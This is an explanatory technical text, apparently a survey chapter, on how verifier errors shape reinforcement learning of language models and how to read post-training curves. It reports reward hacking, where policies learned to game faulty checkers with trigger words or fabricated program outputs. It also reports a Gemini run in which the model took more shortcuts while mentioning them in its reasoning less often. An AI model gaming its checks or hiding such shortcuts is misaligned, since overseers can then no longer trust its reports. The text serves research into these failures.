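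Developers can also change which kind of error a checker tends to make. A language model that reviews only the answers a checker rejects can overturn rejections but not acceptances. It therefore recovers right answers but also accepts more wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' training run, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the language model would accept.

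## How reward errors change what a model learns

Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but errors that the policy can learn to cause may stop or reverse it, even if the verifier makes few mistakes when training starts.

### How random errors weaken the update

Suppose again that a verifier makes random errors, accepting a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejecting a share ρ⁻ of right ones. Youden's J is the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers:

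$$J = (1-\rho^-)-\rho^+ = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the policy is right with probability p, the average reward is ρ⁺ + Jp. Subtracting it as the baseline gives the average advantage of each kind of answer, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\text{right: } (1-\rho^-)-(\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+-(\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the average update by J without changing its direction.

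If the verifier gives the wrong verdict on 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.2 and the average update is a fifth of the size it would be without errors. The random scatter around that average does not shrink, because at a pass rate of 50% the average reward is 0.5 with or without the errors, and each rollout still has an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the square of the average update, so it falls by a factor of 25. The ratio rises in proportion to the number of rollouts, so the developer needs about 25 times as many to restore it.

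At other pass rates the errors also change the variance of the rewards. With q as the average observed reward, the number of rollouts grows by a factor of about:

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,p(1-p)}$$

This assumes that a single rollout's update is mostly sampling noise, which is usual for long answers, and that right and wrong answers have gradients of similar size.

| Random errors | J | Rollouts needed at a 50% pass rate | At a 1% pass rate |
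|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of right answers rejected | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% of wrong answers accepted | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 12 times |
| 40% of each misjudged | 0.2 | 25 times | about 600 times |

On hard prompts, false positives do far more harm than false negatives with the same J. If one answer in 100 is right and the verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, only about one rewarded answer in 11 is right.

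### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, answers to a prompt are either right or wrong, and each group is so large that the luck of sampling averages out. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, σ, so the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/σ. The pass rate p then changes at the rate:

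$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines how the pass rate changes. The pass rate climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. If J is zero, any change is due to chance. A policy that never gets a prompt right stays at zero whatever the verifier does.

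Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training with a verifier with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. By the same reasoning, a J of 0.2 takes five times as many steps. This is less than the factor of 25 above because it counts only average progress. The factor of 25 applies if the developer also wants progress to stand out from random movement as clearly as it would with a perfect verifier.

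The slowdown can still be severe near the end of training. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it sometimes rejects right answers, the error rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, so training ten times as long cuts the remaining errors by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped them at chosen rates. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

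| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. It is unclear whether the noisy policies would eventually catch up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with clear gaps between the policies, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. A developer with a fixed budget would still get a lower final score from slower learning.

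The two rows with a J of 0.3 also fit the formula. At the untrained model's pass rate, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large when all the errors are false negatives. The 1/t² rule, under which a verifier with only false positives does better, doesn't apply here because it requires that few wrong answers remain, and these policies still failed about 80% of the problems.

The collapse at −0.1 is much faster than expected from such a small negative J. One possible reason is that the failing model wrote longer answers. The training software gave zero to any answer over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and pushed J lower.

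With a KL penalty, the final pass rate depends on the size of J. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the pass rate settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. A smaller J weakens the push, so the pass rate settles lower. Suppose the reference model has a pass rate of 50% and a policy trained with a perfect verifier settles at 93%. Under the same penalty and learning rate, the equation of Rad and colleagues gives about 70% for a verifier that misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Longer training doesn't close that gap. With a negative J, the penalty prevents complete collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference model.

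This may help explain why some experiments with purely random flips report large drops in performance. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty but left out clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the drop probably came from the training setup.

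### Flipping 40% of the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped. Accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for a model trained on correct rewards.

Gupta and Joshi report that the experiment used PPO and flipped rewards by question, so the rollouts for a question were either all graded correctly or all graded backwards. With 50% of questions flipped, J is zero, and the policy did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and learning should only have slowed.

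A model whose accuracy rises from 5% to 72% during a run probably already knew most of the mathematics. Lv and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and its accuracy peaked above 70%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model wrote its solutions. If so, the model had relatively little to learn from the verifier, and the verifier's errors could do less harm.

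A smaller model trained on a harder kind of task was less tolerant of reward errors. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* reports that training Qwen-2.5-3B on complex open-ended tasks collapsed with ordinary reward models. Adding the reward for reasoning phrases prevented the collapse.

### Four ways to flip the same share of rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues varied which errors occur together. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In each of the four setups below, a given test result had a 10% chance of being flipped. The scores are the best average rewards on 90 validation problems, graded without errors, with the number of runs in brackets.

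| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All tests for all rollouts in a group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test for all rollouts in a group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test for one rollout | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors in individual rollouts, partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If one rollout in a group of four is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Flipping every reward in the group changes these to −1.73 and 0.58, which exactly reverses the update. If this happens to 10% of groups, each reversed update cancels one correct update, leaving 80% of the average signal.

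Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts can also create updates where there should be none. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem are right. If the whole group is flipped, they all get zero, and GRPO still has nothing to compare. If each rollout has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of such groups end up with mixed rewards, and GRPO penalizes the right answers that were flipped. All-correct groups become common as the policy improves, which may explain some of the difference in the table, though the size of that difference is uncertain with so few runs.

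Two verifiers with the same error rates can give different training signals. Suppose the first reverses every verdict in 20% of groups. Suppose the second has, in each group, a 20% chance of rejecting all right answers and an independent 20% chance of accepting all wrong ones. The second verifier preserves the comparison between right and wrong answers in 64% of groups, reverses it in 4%, and erases it in 32% by giving every rollout the same reward. With either verifier, the average update is 60% of what it would be without errors, but the second verifier's errors add half as much variance.

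The main evidence for the claim in the title comes from Qwen3 8B runs with whole-group flips. Averaged over two late checkpoints, reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs at the tested error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The 95% confidence intervals are wider than these differences, running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at a 20% error rate, and from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7 at 5%. The results are therefore consistent with no harm, but also with a loss that many developers would care about, and Plesner and colleagues say the results do not establish a tolerance threshold.

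Two features of the setup also made the errors less harmful. The program drew new errors each time it returned to a problem, so no problem was permanently misgraded. It also kept an accurate penalty for answers without a code block, which taught the model to format answers correctly even when the test results carried no information. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% group flips. Each setting had only one run.

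### One keyword stalls training, another destroys it

Egashira and colleagues studied errors that the policy can learn to cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can generate without limit and check exactly. They added errors to the checker. In two versions, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt after 500 training steps.

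| Errors in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
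| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the verifier rewarded any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then do the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped. When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. No program ran, so the number was usually wrong, but the verifier still rewarded the answer. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

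No one could have predicted this collapse from J. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so its J is 1 minus the false positive rate and can't fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, such a verifier should never make a policy worse. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, whereas this verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer. As the policy produces more answers of that kind, the false positive rate rises.

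False negatives were much less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the detector did not classify as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

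### Which errors a policy will exploit

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between keywords with two quantities that a researcher can measure before training. One is the keyword's initial frequency, the share of the policy's answers that already contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect verifier:

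$$C_t = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here t is the trigger, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and A* is the advantage computed from correct rewards. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

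| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without giving an answer. A model writes "to the result" while adding correctly, so rewarding that phrase did not displace good arithmetic, but it did remove the incentive to improve. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers as "reason step by", but it was less than half as common and became rarer as the policy learned to solve the problems.

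How often a behavior occurs matters because a policy can't learn from a reward it never receives. It may also matter because rewarded behaviors compete with each other. In a theoretical analysis, Rad and colleagues proved that when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so it may displace right answers or be displaced by them, depending on how common it was at the start.

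The trigger also has to work reliably to destroy the policy. When the "python" rule fired only 80% of the time, it severely delayed training but no longer destroyed the policy. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit it at all. A trigger that works half the time earns more reward than trying to solve the problems when the policy solves only a fifth of them, but less once the policy solves more than half.

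A verifier that makes one model collapse can be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that made the other two models collapse had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted approximate answers, possibly because it could already get close to the right number and earn reward without becoming exact.

A verifier with a lower error rate can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

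Keyword rules are artificial, but with real verifiers, too, policies exploit some errors and not others. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a judge accepted certain stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another study, incomplete MBPP tests raised the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The policy apparently never found a way to produce more of them.

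In another cited study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would correspond to a J of about 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning, so the judges' errors were probably not random.

### Labels that were supposed to be wrong

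A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time its question is used. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made up of the model's own supposedly wrong answers, and its scores still improved considerably. But when Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, eight were right.

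They then used GPT-5 Pro to find other valid answers to each question and GPT-5 to compare them with the labels, and inspected samples by hand. This revealed the 16.4% of labels mentioned earlier that were right. Removing those left 12,769 questions with wrong labels. Compared with training on correct labels, training the same model on these questions with GRPO lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 (a standard set of competition-style problems), 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC (another competition for school students).

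The policy trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. When given several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's. Yet during training it earned about two and a half times as much reward as the policy trained on correct labels. The wrong labels came from mistakes the model already tended to make, so it could easily produce them again, and each reward made the same mistake more likely. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

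As with a wrong majority vote, J is negative on any of these questions where the policy repeats the mistake in the label, and it becomes more negative the more often the policy makes that mistake.

Random labels did even more damage, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The labels were random numbers between 1 and 1,000, which rarely matched the policy's answers, so most groups received no reward. Under GRPO, a response that is the only match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, and nearly all of the training signal may have come from these accidental matches.

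The second part of the study used real human errors. BIRD is a dataset for translating questions into database queries, in which people wrote a reference query for each question. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples, found errors in 372 (62%) and corrected them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected examples and tested them on a corrected benchmark. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples. This is stronger evidence about practice than any experiment with artificial flips, although the error rate is very high and the training set is small.

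### "Good enough" and "destructive"

These two papers mostly describe different errors, although their titles contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random and drew new flips on every pass, so each problem was graded correctly most of the time. Zhu and Kang used fixed labels that matched the model's own mistakes, so a mislabeled question pushed the policy the wrong way on every pass. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way.

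The papers also tested different error rates. The losses of 8 to 10 points come from a key in which every label is wrong. With 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points, well within the confidence intervals of Plesner and colleagues. With 50% wrong labels, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over three points, close to what Lv and colleagues found with 40% of the rewards flipped. The models and tasks differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but at moderate error rates the studies disagree much less than their titles suggest.

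They still disagree about how much loss is acceptable. A developer who saves a lot of money with a cheaper verifier may accept losing three points, but one competing for the top of a benchmark may not. Neither paper covers the kind of errors that Egashira and colleagues planted in their verifiers, where a false positive that starts out rare can become common enough to dominate the policy.

Reward errors may also do damage that accuracy on the training task doesn't measure. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which uncorrected errors in mathematics rewards cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

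### When random rewards seem to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues report that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is surprising because a random reward has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it. They also found that spurious rewards like these often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

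The mislabeled answers that Zhu and Kang found can't explain this result, because rewards assigned by coin toss don't depend on labels. Their own run with random labels doesn't refute the result either, because a random label rewards only the answers that happen to match it, while a coin toss gives every answer the same chance of reward.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping. GRPO usually stops increasing a token's probability once it is about 20% above its old value, and stops reducing it at about 20% below. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so only the lower limit takes effect. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. Qwen, for example, was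 already likely to reason by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the model did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and accuracy rose along with it.

A second explanation is that the model had memorized the benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, inverted rewards, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. Its main evidence, as Gupta and Joshi report it, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 word for word after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

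*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But it treats a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true if the model had learned to solve it. The evidence therefore partly assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

The third explanation, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that the gain depends on how strong the model already is. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. In this account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different answers. The paper's training data is not among Qwen's listed sources, so a model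 is unlikely to have memorized the training questions, but it could still have memorized the test questions.

More than one of these explanations can be partly right. If training makes a policy choose its most likely answers more often, its score will rise on problems where those answers are right, whether the model derived or memorized them. Less random sampling can raise scores substantially even without training. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of problems at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which favors likelier tokens.

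*What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) simulated GRPO without a language model. Coin-toss rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.003. Rewarding the most common answer in each group raised accuracy by 0.116 when that answer was right for 80% of problems, and lowered it by 0.076 when it was right for 20%. The simulator does not model memorized benchmarks or a tendency to write code, so its near-zero result for coin-toss rewards supports the theory of J but does not explain the gain on Qwen.

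### What this means for experiments on Qwen

If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a high score after training with a faulty verifier doesn't prove that the policy learned from the verifier. This affects much of the evidence on reward errors, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies that Gupta and Joshi count use a Qwen model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, so they depend on the benchmark as well as the model.

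The result of Lv and colleagues is the most open to the objection that any reward would have improved the model, because it comes from a Qwen model on MATH-500. Their run with 50% of the rewards flipped is some evidence against this, since that policy did not improve.

Zhu and Kang used the same model as Shao and colleagues but also tested it on competitions held after its release. They then repeated the comparison on database queries with other models. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, and found the same pattern in OLMo.

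The most direct way to check how much a policy learned from its verifier is to compare it with a run trained on random rewards. Rad and colleagues did this in the run with a J of zero, which gained 0.6 points, against 8.0 with correct rewards. In their setup, then, nearly all of the improvement came from the verifier's correct rewards. Without such a run, a researcher can't tell whether a policy that "tolerates" a bad verifier learned from it or would have improved anyway.

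## What post-training curves show and hide

In pretraining, an engineer can follow progress on a single curve, the next-token loss on text the model has not seen. If that loss falls, the model has become better at predicting text. Post-training software plots several curves that measure different things.

| Line | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | How improbable the model found the tokens that came next | Lower means better prediction of that text |
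| Reward-model loss | How improbable the reward model found the annotators' choices | Lower is better, but disagreement sets a floor well above zero |
| Policy-gradient objective | The advantages of recent rollouts, weighted by how far the policy has moved since it wrote them | Its value does not track progress |
| Mean training reward | The average score the training grader gave the latest rollouts | Higher means more reward, deserved or not |
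| KL divergence | How far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's | A distance, neither good nor bad in itself |
| Held-out score | The average score on prompts left out of training | Higher is better if the grader is right |

### A loss that stays near zero

Many training programs plot the negative of the policy-gradient objective and label it "loss", as if it were comparable to the loss in pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a common form of the objective. Without clipping, it is:

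$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + \dots + w_GA_G}{G}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and A_i and w_i are the advantage and weight of rollout i. The weight is the average of a ratio ρ over the rollout's tokens. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

At the first update after sampling, the policy has not changed, so every ratio is 1 and the objective equals the average advantage. Advantages are measured from the group's mean reward, so they average to zero. In the capital-city example, one advantage of 1.73 cancels three of −0.58. The objective would also be zero if the policy had been right three times out of four.

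The update is not zero, because making the correct reply more probable would raise the objective. The objective's value is always zero only because it is measured relative to the current model.

If the program makes several updates from the same rollouts, the objective usually rises a little above zero and returns to zero with the next batch. The rise reflects how far the policy has moved since it generated those rollouts.

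The plotted loss can also rise during a successful run, for reasons unrelated to quality. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the loss at the first update on each batch equals the penalty alone. The penalty usually starts at zero, because the policy and the reference model start out identical, and rises as training moves them apart.

Some programs average the objective over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each rollout first. If the correct reply has 100 tokens and the three wrong ones have 300 each, the objective is −0.35 instead of zero, although the policy's accuracy is the same.

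### How much a batch average jitters

The mean training reward measures something developers care about, but it varies from step to step even if the policy stays the same. The average of n independent measurements with standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√n.

- A million token losses with a standard deviation of 2 nats give a standard error of 0.002 nats.
- Among 1,024 pass-or-fail rewards at a pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

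Neither set of measurements is really independent. Rollouts for the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, and tokens in the same document tend to be easy or hard together. If each prompt or document supplies m measurements, and any two of them have a correlation of c, the standard error becomes:

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

Suppose the 1,024 rewards come from 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, the correlation c between rewards on the same prompt is 1, and the standard error is 6.3 points. Real prompts fall between this extreme and full independence. If the million token losses come from 500 documents of 2,000 tokens each, a correlation of 0.01 between losses in the same document raises the standard error from 0.002 to 0.009 nats.

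Jitter looks larger on a reward curve partly because the curve covers a smaller range. A model that starts by guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats, and training may bring it down to about 2. Jitter of 0.002 or even 0.009 nats is invisible on that scale. If reinforcement learning raises a pass rate from 40% to 60%, jitter of 1.6 points is 8% of the gain. Individual steps are a poor measure of progress in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, since late in pretraining the loss can take thousands of steps to fall by 0.002 nats.

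Each step also uses different prompts, so a hard batch lowers the reward even if the policy has improved. Some training programs deliberately change the mix of prompts. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any prompt once the policy solved it at least 90% of the time. If a policy solves half its prompts 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, it averages 70%. Removing the easy half would cut the plotted average to 45% without any change in the policy.

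The policy changes between steps too, and the grader's error rate can change with it.

Khatri and colleagues avoided much of this by tracking a held-out score. Every 100 steps, the policy answered the same 1,000 prompts 16 times each. Because the prompts are fixed, the standard error of the score for a given policy is at most 0.4 points if the answers are independent. Their training batches had 48 prompts with 16 answers each, which implies a standard error between 1.8 and 7.2 points at a 50% pass rate.

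### Jitter and drift

Averaging over more steps reduces jitter, which makes the curve look more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct drift, in which the reward gradually moves away from the quality it is supposed to measure.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by majority vote. At first it matched or beat a model trained with correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its scores fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied the batch size, the KL penalty and other settings across five methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or being confident. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

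However, the policy did not always collapse when the reward rose. With only 32 training problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached its maximum, and the policy did not collapse in any of the three runs. It collapsed in all three runs with 512 problems. A developer could not have told from the reward curve alone whether the policy had collapsed.

A warning sign can also disappear while the problem gets worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

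- Terms related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who plotted only the shortcut terms would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. These changes come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so their sizes may not carry over to larger runs.

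### What a held-out score can miss

Holding out prompts does not remove the grader's errors. If the same faulty grader scores responses to both the training prompts and the held-out ones, a policy that learns to exploit its errors will get higher scores on both.

Gains in the score may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches soon stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out score kept rising. Larger batches avoided this.

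Outside benchmarks are often small; AIME, for example, has 30 problems a year. If a model has a 50% chance on each, one attempt at every problem gives a standard error of 9 points. Averaging 32 attempts per problem cuts this to 1.6 points, but the result still describes only those 30 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under standard conditions. The published and standardized AIME 2024 scores differed by 7.9 points for one model and 6.1 for another. It attributes such gaps to differences in the number of attempts, the prompt template and the dataset version, as well as to real differences between models.

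More attempts can't remove the variation between training runs. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times, their estimates of its final pass rate varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction. They therefore treated differences of less than 2 points between recipes as meaningless. A paper that compares one run of each method can easily report a gain of that size by chance.

A model can also raise its score by answering questions it used to leave blank. Tu and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on factual questions. The original left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the trained version left 63. On the questions both versions attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the original and 17.1% for the trained version. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the extra guesses can only help the score, but a user may prefer a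 model that admits it doesn't know.

An average over single attempts can also hide a drop in the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured how many problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, their models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. The Qwen model trained on mathematics also used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. This narrowing may be acceptable in a finished product that answers once, but it leaves later training with fewer successes to reinforce.

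### Instability with correct rewards

Some jumps in the curves arise because the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains the policy use different numerical routines. The same parameters therefore give slightly different token probabilities in each program. As a result, the ratio ρ is not exactly 1 even before the first update, and the policy is trained on answers sampled from a slightly different policy. If each token's probability is off by a random 1%, the probability of a whole 10,000-token answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.7.

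Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. In one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the estimated final pass rate from 52% to 61% with the same rewards. A developer who saw only the lower training curve might have blamed the grader. In the researchers' finished recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

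Length limits can also destabilize a run. In the same experiments, training usually broke down once the limit was cutting off 10–15% of answers, and performance did not recover without intervention.

Pass-or-fail rewards can make the size of the update swing even when every answer is graded correctly. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and plotted the size of the gradient (its norm). The norm sometimes fell below 0.01 because nearly all the rollouts in each group had the same reward. At other times it jumped above 5, which they attribute to newly successful answers getting very large advantages. Test accuracy also fluctuated.

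Their remedy was to add random noise to every reward. The gradient norm became steadier, and they report that the policy needed only about a tenth of the training steps to match ordinary GRPO. But a steadier gradient norm does not mean the reward signal is better. If every rollout in a group has the same reward, the added noise is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a full-sized update in a random direction. Random rewards alone can raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores, so the experiment would be more convincing on other models.

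Pretraining curves also spike. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on an earlier family of models, notes that large transformers "are known to suffer from training instabilities". A sudden jump in the next-token loss can mean that the batch was unusual or that an update damaged the model. The developer can tell which by recomputing the loss on a fixed set of text. After a sudden drop in reward, the developer also has to check whether the grader or the program that generates the rollouts has changed.

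### Predictable averages

None of this prevents the average result of a long run from being predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted the held-out pass rate R to the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their largest run with the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unsettled first 1,500. The fitted curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours and put the ceiling at 64.5%.

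Predicting the result of doubling the compute was an easier test than it sounds. According to the fitted values, the policy had made about 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000. That left about three percentage points of pass rate to predict, or fewer if the policy started above zero. The choice of formula still mattered, because a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same results.

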